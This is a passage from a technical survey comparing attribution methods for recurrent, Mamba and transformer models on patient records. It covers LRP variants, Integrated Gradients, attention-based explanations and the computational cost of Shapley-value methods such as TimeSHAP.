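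Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used two tests that don't involve deletion. In the first, they shuffled sentences from newsgroup posts, joined them in groups of ten, and had a network predict the topic. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a post on the predicted topic. In the second, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and a method scored a hit if its top word was the subject of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of hits, with verb results for correct predictions only. For LRP and DeepLIFT, they treated gates as fixed weights, which has the same effect as giving all relevance to the signal.

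| Method | Topic, GRU | Topic, LSTM | Verb, GRU | Verb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 82 | 78 | 91 | 85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81 | 60 | 90 | 78 |
| Gradient times input | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Occlusion of one word | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Random word | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

LRP and DeepLIFT clearly outperform the gradient methods on the LSTM but have almost no advantage over Integrated Gradients on the GRU. Part of their lead may come from the settings. Poerner and colleagues used 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, fewer than the translation LSTM mentioned earlier required, and say that smaller intervals may be needed. The verb test also measures plausibility to some extent, because a network may rely on a word other than the subject. In "few if any events in history", for example, "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural.

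An earlier comparison by Ancona and others found that LRP and DeepLIFT performed poorly on an LSTM. Arras, Osman and colleagues attribute this result to how the comparison passed relevance through products. It used the ordinary gradient, which gives the full amount to each factor. On the toy model, a and b² would each get 18, for a total of 36.

### Vanishing saliency

Relevance has to pass back through every later step to reach an early measurement. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that, in a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on current measurements, the relevance of a value T steps back includes the product of the T forget gates since then as a factor. If every forget gate is 0.99, this product is 0.79 after 24 hourly steps, but 0.055 after the 288 five-minute steps that cover the same day.

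A low score for an old measurement may be faithful. The forget gates shrink the measurement's contribution to the memory by the same factor, so this simplified network makes little use of it. Vanishing saliency is a fault of the attribution method when an early input still determines the prediction but its gradient has vanished.

The gradient in a recurrent network can be tiny for the input that determined the state. Consider a network with one neuron, h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), that starts from 0 and receives an input of 1 at the first step and zeros afterwards. The first input pushes the state up, and the factor of 2 holds it near 0.96. Without that input, the state would stay at 0. Ten steps later, the gradient with respect to the first input is about 0.00000002, while the gradient with respect to the latest input is 0.08. A heatmap of gradients would therefore highlight the last step,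 even though its input was zero.

Integrated Gradients solves this problem in theory, since its exact score for the first input is 0.96. But almost all the slope lies very close to the zero baseline, so an approximation with 50 equally spaced steps gives less than 0.001. The error would at least show up as a completeness gap. LRP assigns the first input the full 0.96 in a single backward pass, because it passes relevance through tanh unchanged and the previous state is the only contributor at each later step.

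In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues found that the saliency of standard recurrent networks, including gated ones, favoured later steps on synthetic series with informative values at known times. On brain scans of people performing various tasks, saliency identified important regions only in the last few time steps. They changed the network so that each step can attend directly to earlier inputs, which shortens the path back to those inputs. Hospitals that already have a trained LSTM would need to retrain it to use this method.

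High relevance late in a sequence can also reflect the data. In the film reviews, LRP assigned most of the relevance to the second half of the sentence for every class except neutral. The LSTM processed each sentence in both directions, so forgetting early words can't fully explain this. Arras, Montavon and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to put their strongest judgments at the end. In intensive-care records, too, a patient's latest measurements are often the most informative. High scores in the final hours therefore need to be checked against a model or a simulated record in which an early event is known to matter.

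### State-space models

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, has brought these questions back. It handles long sequences at a cost that grows only in proportion to their length, and *EHRMamba* (2024) applies it to hospital records. Its core is a state-space model:

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

Mamba computes B_t, C_t and the step size that determines A_t from the current input, so they act much like the gates of an LSTM. A_t controls how much of the old state remains. The epsilon rule again does not cover the products of these terms with the state or input.

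*MambaLRP* (2024) identifies three parts of Mamba where gradient times input violates conservation: the state-space step, the multiplicative gate, and the activation function SiLU, which computes x·sigmoid(x). At x = −1, SiLU outputs −0.27, but gradient times input passes back only −0.07. *MambaLRP* treats the sigmoid as a fixed weight, which restores the full −0.27. It also treats A_t, B_t and C_t in the state-space step as fixed, and divides relevance equally between the two factors at the gate.

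Splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal did badly in the LSTM tests, but Mamba's gate is different. It is the SiLU of a weighted sum, so its values can exceed 1 and it can carry a signal of its own. Treating A_t, B_t and C_t as constants has the same drawback as ignoring an LSTM's gates. If a drug code affects the state only by making the model discard older events, the state-space step assigns it no relevance for that effect. The evaluation in *MambaLRP* used text and image models and did not test faithfulness on patient records.

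## What changes when the model is a transformer?

The rules for LSTM gates and for Mamba both treat part of the network as a fixed number. Transformers raise the same question in every layer, because an attention layer uses the record to compute the weights with which it averages that record. To update one event, it computes

a_j = q · k_j / √d

s_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

o = Σ_j s_j · v_j

The query q comes from the event that the layer is updating, and the key k_j and value v_j come from event j. The first line compares the query with each key to get a score a_j, where d is the length of the key. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into weights s_j that sum to one. The third line averages the values using these weights.

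Three operations in a transformer make attribution difficult: the product of attention weights and values (and the similar product of queries and keys), the softmax, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step around the attention layers.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(ε + Var)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that gradient times input keeps only this fraction of the relevance on the way back through the layer:

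1 − Var / (ε + Var)

With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 0.00001, only about 0.00001 of the relevance remains after one step.

Gradient-times-input scores add up to the effect of increasing all inputs by the same percentage. Layer normalisation cancels any such increase, so the total is close to zero.

The individual scores can still be large. For the vector (1, 3, 1, 3), the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the second entry becomes 1 after normalisation. Ignoring ε, the two ways of explaining that 1 are:

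| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Same, with the standard deviation held constant | −0.25 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1 |

The second row shows Ali and colleagues' fix, which treats the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. This makes the layer linear, so relevance passes through it intact.

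### Constant attention weights: CP-LRP

Products cause the opposite error, overstating an input's effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a query and a key both depend on one number, X = 3. The query is 4X = 12, the key is 5X = 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives X a score of 360 because it counts the full 180 twice, once through the query and once through the key.

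In an attention head, the weights and the values depend on the same events. Ali and colleagues show that the error this causes in gradient times input depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the head averages. The method therefore overstates the contribution of some heads and understates that of others. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the method's attribution scores was almost anticorrelated with the output being explained.

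They solve this by treating the attention weights as constants too. The output o is then an ordinary weighted sum, so the epsilon rule can divide its relevance among the values, and the queries and keys get none. This is the signal-takes-all rule for LSTMs, with the attention weight in place of the gate. Later papers call the method CP-LRP. In practice, a programmer blocks gradients through the attention weights and the standard deviation, then runs gradient times input as usual. The method therefore takes no more computation than a plain gradient.

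To test it, Ali and colleagues started from a sentence of blank tokens and restored the real words in order of relevance, highest first. The table gives the average probability of the correct class during this process, where higher is better. For the molecules in the last column, they added atoms to an empty graph.

| | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
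| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Constant standard deviation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from layer normalisation. Constant attention weights help little on their own and make two of the four results slightly worse.

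They also have the drawback seen with gates. Suppose an insulin code makes the model attend to old glucose results that it would otherwise ignore. CP-LRP credits the glucose results but gives the insulin code no credit for redirecting attention to them.

### Relevance through the weights: AttnLRP

Achtibat and others proposed AttnLRP in 2024 to recover this missing credit. It keeps the constant standard deviation but sends relevance through the attention weights. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe its two new rules. At a product, each factor gets half the relevance. At the softmax, the score a_j receives

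R(a_j) = a_j · [ R(s_j) − s_j · Σ_k R(s_k) ]

where R(s_j) is the relevance of the weight s_j. This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone.

If an attention output has a relevance of 2, the values get 1 and the attention weights get 1. Suppose two events have scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight gets all of the weights' relevance. The softmax rule then assigns 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first score and 0 to the second, so 0.76 is lost. The remaining 0.24 is split equally between the query and the key. With other numbers, the softmax rule can also create relevance.

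Arras and colleagues defend the loss of relevance by comparing it to a bias term. When all attention scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal, nonzero weights, so part of its output does not come from the scores. This is a reason to leave some relevance at the softmax, but the relevance scores of the inputs then no longer add up to the prediction.

### The order of multiplication

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each product makes the result depend on how the network groups its factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with x₁·x₂·x₃ = 2·3·4 = 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁·x₂ gets the other 12, which then splits into 6 each for x₁ and x₂.

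| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computed as x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values with a zero baseline, either way | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out removes one input at a time, like occlusion. It depends only on the function, so the grouping cannot affect its scores, although here they total three times the output. DeepSHAP's scores do depend on the grouping, and on the toy model AttnLRP gives the same scores as DeepSHAP for each grouping.

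You et al. then built two small image classifiers with identical weights and outputs. Both used attention without a softmax, so they could multiply queries, keys and values in either order. The two networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79, whereas their Integrated Gradients maps matched perfectly. A standard transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, so it can't change their order. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary clinical transformers than about newer designs with linear attention.

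### Leave-one-out, deletion and conservation

You et al. compared the two methods on a real transformer. They fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two sets of film reviews, then measured the correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores. They also deleted words one after another. The deletion gap in the table is the average output when the lowest-scored words are deleted first, minus the average when the highest-scored words are deleted first, so a larger gap is better.

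| | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, but there is almost no difference on the longer IMDB reviews. You and colleagues switched off the softmax rule in selected layers and traced most of the disagreement to the middle and later layers. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error.

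That conclusion treats leave-one-out as the truth, but in the table, its deletion gap on IMDB is less than half that of either propagation method. A long review contains many words that convey the same message, so removing any one of them changes the model's output little, and leave-one-out ranks them all low. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a questionable goal for records full of repeated measurements.

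In the deletion results, AttnLRP does better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB. You and colleagues acknowledge that AttnLRP had done better in earlier insertion and deletion tests. Arras and colleagues used a version of the verb test from the LSTM comparisons, counting a hit if one of a method's two top tokens belonged to the subject. AttnLRP scored higher than CP-LRP on BERT (78% to 69%) and on a small Llama 3 model (88% to 69%), but lower on the small version of GPT-2 (71% to 74%). Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changed between models with such similar components.

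In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how much relevance AttnLRP and CP-LRP conserve in transformers that classify images. AttnLRP retained 0.29 of it and CP-LRP retained 0.82. They therefore chose CP-LRP as their default, even though AttnLRP located objects better on a standard vision transformer. The choice between the methods depends on whether the scores must add up or only need to rank the inputs.

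A total far from the prediction can also reveal a programming error. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to image transformers containing layers for which it has no rules. In four of the five models, the total relevance at the input fell to zero. The maps still looked convincing, with the highest-scored pixel inside the object in 80% to 93% of the images. They warn that a single normalisation layer without its special rule is enough to cause this, and the software gives no error message. Hospitals that adapt these methods to their own transformers should compare the sum of the scores with the logit to catch such errors, although a correct total does not show that the individual scores are right.

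### Self-repair and GIM

The softmax also hides the influence of duplicated information, an effect Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing the second score alone has no effect either. Only suppressing both lowers the output to 0.

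Gradients miss the effect as well. If g_j is the slope of the model's output in the weight s_j, the slope in the score a_j is

s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k)

The two positions with nonzero attention weight have equal values, so their slopes g are equal. The third position has a different slope, but its weight is zero. The gradient is therefore zero, however strongly the output depends on the pair. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the same gradient, so it also assigns zero relevance to both scores. CP-LRP avoids the problem only because it never assigns relevance to attention scores.

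Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every text they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per text on average, depending on the model and dataset. Self-repair is probably also common when models process clinical records, because the same diabetes code may appear at twenty visits and forward-filling repeats a laboratory value for hours.

The GIM method (gradient interaction modifications) changes the backward pass in three places and leaves the prediction unchanged. It treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, as CP-LRP does, and halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does. It also introduces a new softmax step, which recomputes the attention weights after dividing all scores by a temperature of 2 and uses these flatter weights for the gradient.

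With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the slope for the first score depends on the product of the first and third weights, which is 0.0017. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the product rises to 0.019, about eleven times as much. The flatter distribution gives more weight to positions with different values, so the differences in the formula no longer all vanish.

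The new part matters less than the two borrowed ones. Edin and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the prediction after removing the highest-scored inputs, for seven language models on six text datasets, and also tested several models with one modification missing. These are the results for a Llama model with a billion parameters that answered yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Comprehensiveness |
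|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 |
| GIM | 0.69 |
| GIM without the higher temperature | 0.68 |
| GIM without halving at products | 0.45 |
| GIM without the constant standard deviation | 0.36 |

GIM had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset, often by a small margin. In some cases the temperature lowered its score. For a Qwen model that checked factual claims, GIM scored 0.51 with the temperature and 0.62 without it, while AttnLRP scored 0.61.

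Edin and colleagues also question whether an explanation should always measure the joint effect. GIM assumes that a change to the input affects all the interacting attention scores together. This assumption suits a doctor who asks whether the patient's diabetes matters, because the answer concerns all twenty codes. If she asks whether last Tuesday's code matters, the right answer is the effect of removing that code alone, which may be zero.

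### Can additive scores describe a transformer?

A more general objection also depends on repetition. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot represent an additive model, in which every event has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weights plus a constant.

In the proof, the network's input is a single event repeated any number of times. The attention weights sum to one and the values are identical, so their weighted average is the same for every sequence length. Each layer therefore passes identical vectors to the next, and the output stays the same however many layers the network has. An additive model would have to add the event's weight to its output with each repeat. A transformer therefore cannot match an additive model unless that model's output is constant or depends on the first event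 alone.

Real transformers also receive information about position or time, which the proof leaves out. In principle, a network could use this information to work out the length of the record and undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to do so for every possible sequence. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with position information, on artificial sentences in which each word had a fixed weight. When they repeated the word "perfect", the correct output rose linearly, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Simple ReLU networks followed the rise well.

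The proof also requires sequences of different lengths. A transformer that always reads 24 hourly steps could represent an additive model by giving every step an attention weight of 1/24 and multiplying the average by 24 in a later layer. The objection is therefore stronger for event lists and for models that predict at every step from a growing record than for fixed-size grids.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that a single score per input cannot describe how a transformer behaves when inputs are removed. This does not contradict completeness, which only concerns how the scores divide a single prediction. Suppose a record contains only one diabetes code, repeated twenty times, and the model ignores position. Each copy's Shapley value is one-twentieth of the prediction's rise over an empty record, so the scores add up correctly. Someone who reads them as removal effects would expect removing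 nineteen copies to eliminate 95% of the rise, but the prediction would not change. Any model with interactions, including a·b², has this problem to some degree, so the theorem limits how the scores can be interpreted but does not show that they are wrong.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which describes each event by two numbers. The value v is the output that the event would produce alone, and the importance s determines how much weight it gets beside other events:

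F = Σ_i α_i · v_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If a high lactate has v = 2 and s = 1, and a normal heart rate has v = 0 and s = 0, together they give 1.46. Adding a second high lactate raises this to 1.69, and further repeats never raise it above 2.

When up to ten random words were removed, SLALOM predicted the model's output with as much as 70% less error than the next-best method. It had no such advantage in ranking words. When Leemann and colleagues combined its two numbers into one score and deleted words in order of that score, the result on IMDB equalled SHAP's on average. The second number is useful for predicting how a change to the record will affect the output, but probably not for finding the most important entries.

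### Attention weights as explanations

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against using attention weights as attributions, even though the model has already computed them and they sum to one. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. In the self-repair example, where the values are 1, 1 and 0, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 produce the same output as weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

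Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one prediction at a time while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A trained model computes these weights from the input, so a fair test must check whether a whole model could learn the alternative weights. They also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another exists. Whether attention counts as an explanation then depends on whether the reader wants one possible account of a prediction or the only one.

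Raw attention weights can be unfaithful because they show how much of each value the layer copies but not what the value contains. An event with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The weights are also never negative, so they can't separate findings that raise the risk from findings that lower it.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weight matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the input, but it ignores the value vectors. You et al. cite evidence that transformers can perform well with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones, which suggests that much of the useful computation happens outside the learned attention patterns.

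### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a correction in 2021 that combines each attention weight with its gradient. For a transformer that reads one sequence, it works as follows:

1. Run the model and keep the matrix of attention weights A from every head. Each row belongs to the event that the layer is updating, and each column to an event it attends to.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen output in every attention weight.
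3. Multiply weights and gradients entry by entry, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads of the layer. Call the result Ā.
4. Start with a matrix R that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From the first layer to the last, replace R with R + Ā·R. The added R represents the residual connection, which carries each event's old vector past the attention layer.
5. Read the scores from the row of the token that the model uses for its prediction.

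The gradient reintroduces the values, because the derivative of the model's output with respect to a weight s_j is the value v_j multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to o. Suppose the final token attends to creatinine, lactate and age with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the gradients are −1, 2 and 0.5. The products are −0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. Negative products are set to zero, so the scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.05. Creatinine has the largest weight but a score of zero, because attending to it lowers the predicted risk.

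The fourth step multiplies the entries along each indirect route and adds up the products. If the final token has an entry of 0.5 for an insulin code in the second layer, and the insulin code has an entry of 0.4 for a glucose result in the first layer, the glucose result receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through that route.

Within one head, attention weight times gradient equals the quantity CP-LRP passes to the value, if both use the same gradient from the layers above. Unlike CP-LRP, the weight-times-gradient method then sets negative products to zero. This removes every protective finding and leaves scores with no fixed total, so they do not satisfy completeness. A related version by the same researchers replaces the plain attention weights with their relevance under LRP. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) builds on that version and keeps only the heads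 it identifies as important.

In the word-restoring test of Ali and colleagues, gradient-weighted attention scored 0.872 on IMDB, compared with 0.738 for attention rollout and 0.708 for last-layer weights. Plain gradient times input scored higher, at 0.920, despite its faults in layer normalisation. On the molecules, gradient-weighted attention scored 0.675 and gradient times input scored 0.646. CP-LRP scored higher than both methods on each dataset.

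## What do the methods cost on long patient records?

CP-LRP, AttnLRP and gradient-weighted attention each explain a prediction with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Exact Shapley values for the same prediction can take more passes than any computer could run. On long records, the computation required can therefore rule out a method regardless of its axioms or test scores.

### Passes per explanation

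As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. The table shows how many passes each method needs to explain one prediction, both for n input cells and for the 465,696 cells of a seven-day HiRID stay (2,016 steps × 231 variables).

| Method | Passes for n cells | Passes for the HiRID stay |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP, gradient-weighted attention | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
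| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | 100 for m = 50 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | n + 1 forward | 465,697 |
| KernelSHAP, one baseline | one forward per sampled set | at least 465,695 for a unique solution |
| Exact Shapley values, one baseline | 2ⁿ forward | a number with 140,189 digits |

If a forward pass takes a millisecond, occlusion needs about 8 minutes to produce one map of this stay. That is tolerable for a single patient, but mapping all 23,643 stays in the benchmark's training set would take 127 days. Yadav and Subbian call processing the cells one by one infeasible. Occlusion can also blank out a window of several cells at once, but they note that the run time is still extremely high when the windows are short.

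KernelSHAP lets the analyst choose the number of sampled sets, but its regression has one unknown score per cell. With fewer sets than unknowns, many different attributions fit the sample equally well, and choosing one requires an extra assumption, such as a lasso penalty. The regression also needs a matrix with a row and a column for every cell, which would take up about 1.7 terabytes. Each set is run once per background patient, so 1,000 sets with 100 background patients take 100,000 forward passes.

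Exact Shapley values are feasible only below about 20 to 25 inputs, according to Ancona and colleagues. The exact calculation runs the model on every subset of the inputs, so each added input doubles the number of passes. At a millisecond per pass, 25 inputs take about 9 hours and 40 inputs take about 35 years. Even if each of the 231 variables counts as a single input for the whole week, there are still about 3 × 10⁶⁹ subsets.

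The compute gap between occlusion and Integrated Gradients narrows when a model makes a prediction at every step and each prediction needs its own attribution map. In a causal model, one forward pass computes all 2,016 predictions, so the same 465,697 occlusion passes provide every map. Integrated Gradients needs separate backward passes for each prediction, for a total of 100,800 with 50 steps. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, occlusion takes about 3,000 times as much compute as Integrated Gradients for one map and about twice as much for all 2,016.

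### Longer records make each pass slower

A recurrent network does the same work at every time step, so the time for a pass grows in proportion to the length of the record. Full attention compares every step with every other step, so its work grows with the square of the length. Switching from an hourly grid, with 168 steps a week, to the five-minute grid multiplies the work of a GRU by 12 and the number of attention weights by 144, from 28,224 to about 4.1 million per head and layer. (The other parts of a transformer grow only in proportion to the length.)

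On the finer grid, each occlusion pass takes more compute, and occlusion needs more passes because there are 12 times as many cells to remove. Its total compute rises 144-fold for a GRU and up to 1,728-fold for a transformer. Integrated Gradients needs the same number of passes if 50 steps are still enough.

Backward passes also need more memory. A forward pass can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but back-propagation needs the intermediate results from every layer and time step. For a transformer with four layers of eight heads, the attention weights for one 2,016-step record take up about 520 megabytes. Processing all 50 points of Integrated Gradients at once would take 26 gigabytes for these weights alone. Analysts can save memory by processing the points in smaller batches, or by having the software recompute intermediate results during the backward pass,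 which takes longer.

### Can a clever algorithm avoid the 2ⁿ sets?

For some models, exact Shapley values can be computed without enumerating sets. In a linear model with independent inputs, each value is the coefficient times the difference between the input and its mean. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, with independent inputs, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from completeness, since subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction gives the average output. For the other direction, they recover the scores by computing the average output under several input distributions and solving a system of linear equations.

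Averaging is easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and networks with sigmoid activations. #P-hard means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would also solve a large class of counting problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The choice between logit and probability therefore affects computation time as well as the scores. The logit of a logistic regression is linear, so each of its Shapley values takes one multiplication, while computing exact values for the probability is #P-hard.

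Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for recurrent networks even with a single baseline, the simplest version of the problem. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* using a voting game in which a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. If three players have 5, 5 and 1 votes and the quota is 10, the third player never changes the result. With many players, deciding whether a given player never changes the result is coNP-complete, a known class of hard problems. They build a recurrent network with ReLU activations that simulates the game, so that an input's Shapley value is above zero exactly when that player's votes can change the result. Even deciding whether a score is zero is therefore hard for such networks. The interventional version is also hard, even when the inputs are independent.

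Linear recurrent networks are an exception. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) found in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact interventional values for these networks can be computed in polynomial time, and much faster still with many processors working in parallel. This result doesn't cover the GRU and LSTM, which are not linear. They also studied networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. For these, the problem is tractable if the number of neurons per layer has a fixed limit, but remains hard if only the number of layers is limited.

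These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they do not rule out good approximations or particular trained networks for which exact values are easy to compute. However, even a polynomial-time method can be too slow. Ancona and colleagues' approximation method, DASP, considers each input together with a random set of k others. It passes the mean and variance of these random inputs through the network rather than running every set separately. It needs two passes for each input and each k, or up to 2n² passes for n inputs. That is about 107,000 passes for 231 inputs and 430 billion for the full grid.

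### How much do sampled scores vary?

In the toy model with a zero baseline, a single random order gives input *a* an attribution of either 0 or 18, while its Shapley value is 9. Averaging over 100 random orders gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.9. Reducing that error to 0.09 takes 10,000 orders, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

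Pairing each order with its reverse works much better here. One of the two always gives 0 and the other 18, so the average of a single pair is exactly 9. KernelSHAP can similarly pair each sampled set with its complement. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *FastSHAP* on three datasets with 12, 60 and 96 inputs. To reach a fixed accuracy, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations without pairing and 250 to 1,000 with it.

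*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds confidence intervals and a way to detect when the sample is large enough. Both are useful because KernelSHAP attributions can pass a completeness check even when the sample is too small.

### Pruning and grouping with TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* adapts KernelSHAP to sequences by reducing the number of players. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) designed it for a GRU that detects bank fraud. It can treat each event as one player, or each variable across the whole sequence. To remove a player, it replaces all of that player's cells with averages from the training data.

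It also merges the distant past into a single player:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, so that there are two players, the older part and the newer part.
2. Compute their exact Shapley values, which takes only four sets.
3. If the older part's score is below a tolerance η in absolute value, treat that part as one player from now on.
4. Otherwise, move the split one event further back and repeat.

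For a 2,016-step stay, this search takes at most about 4,000 forward passes, since two of the four sets are the same at every split. Bento and colleagues tested it on 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, sampling up to 32,000 sets for each. That limit covers every possible set for sequences of up to about 15 events, so their scores are exact. The last column gives the standard deviation of the scores over ten runs, divided by their mean.

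| Tolerance η | Median number of events to explain | Sequences with exact scores | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Without pruning, the standard deviation of the scores across runs was larger than their mean, even with 32,000 samples. Bento and colleagues chose a pruning tolerance of 0.025, at which the standard deviation is still about as large as the mean. Some sequences also remain long after pruning, and the longest still had 1,130 events at this tolerance.

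Pruning suits fraud detection because the evidence is recent. The latest event alone accounted for 41% of the score on average. In a hospital record, though, an old diagnosis may matter as much as yesterday's blood test. The tolerance also needs adjusting for rare outcomes. A change of 0.025 is small for a fraud score of 0.84, but it is more than half of a predicted risk of 0.04. If one early event raises the risk and another lowers it by the same amount, their combined score can fall below the tolerance even though both matter.

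To score single cells, TimeSHAP first finds the most important variables and events. Each cell where an important variable intersects an important event becomes its own player. The remaining cells of each important variable form one player, as do those of each important event. All other cells form two more players, one for the pruned past and one for the rest. With three variables and two events, this gives 6 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13 players and 8,192 sets of players, however large the grid is.

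*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to intensive-care models that predict at every time step. The extended method explains each prediction using the steps up to that time, which multiplies the computation by the number of predictions.

A simpler option is to cut the record into segments of consecutive time points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of choosing the segments, including equal lengths. Hourly segments would reduce the HiRID grid to 38,808 players and daily segments to 1,617, both still far too many for exact Shapley values. To score single time points, the paper normalises by segment length so that the points' scores add up to the segment's score. If every point gets an equal share,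 a five-minute fall in blood pressure scores no higher than any other five minutes in the same hourly segment.

### Grouping changes the scores

A group's score can differ from the sum of its cells' separate scores. Suppose the output is x₁·x₂·x₃ = 2·3·4 = 24, with a zero baseline. The output stays at 0 until all three cells are known, so the last player in each order gets all 24. When each cell is its own player, each comes last in a third of the orders and scores 8. If cells 1 and 2 form one player, that player and cell 3 each come last in half the orders and score 12. The group therefore scores 12, although its two cells scored 16 in total when separate, and cell 3 rises from 8 to 12.

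The same thing happens in the toy model if forward-filling copies a blood test result, b, into two cells and the model multiplies a by both. With three separate players, a scores 6 and the two copies of b score 12 together. With the copies grouped as one player, a and b score 9 each. If the result filled 72 cells and the model multiplied a by all of them, a would get 1/73 of the total without grouping and half with it.

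A group's score can differ from the sum of its cells' scores only when an interaction involves at least two cells inside the group and at least one outside it. The two are therefore equal in a model that adds up separate effects, or in which cells interact only in pairs. Gates and attention layers can create larger interactions, so TimeSHAP's score for a variable need not equal the sum of its cell scores.

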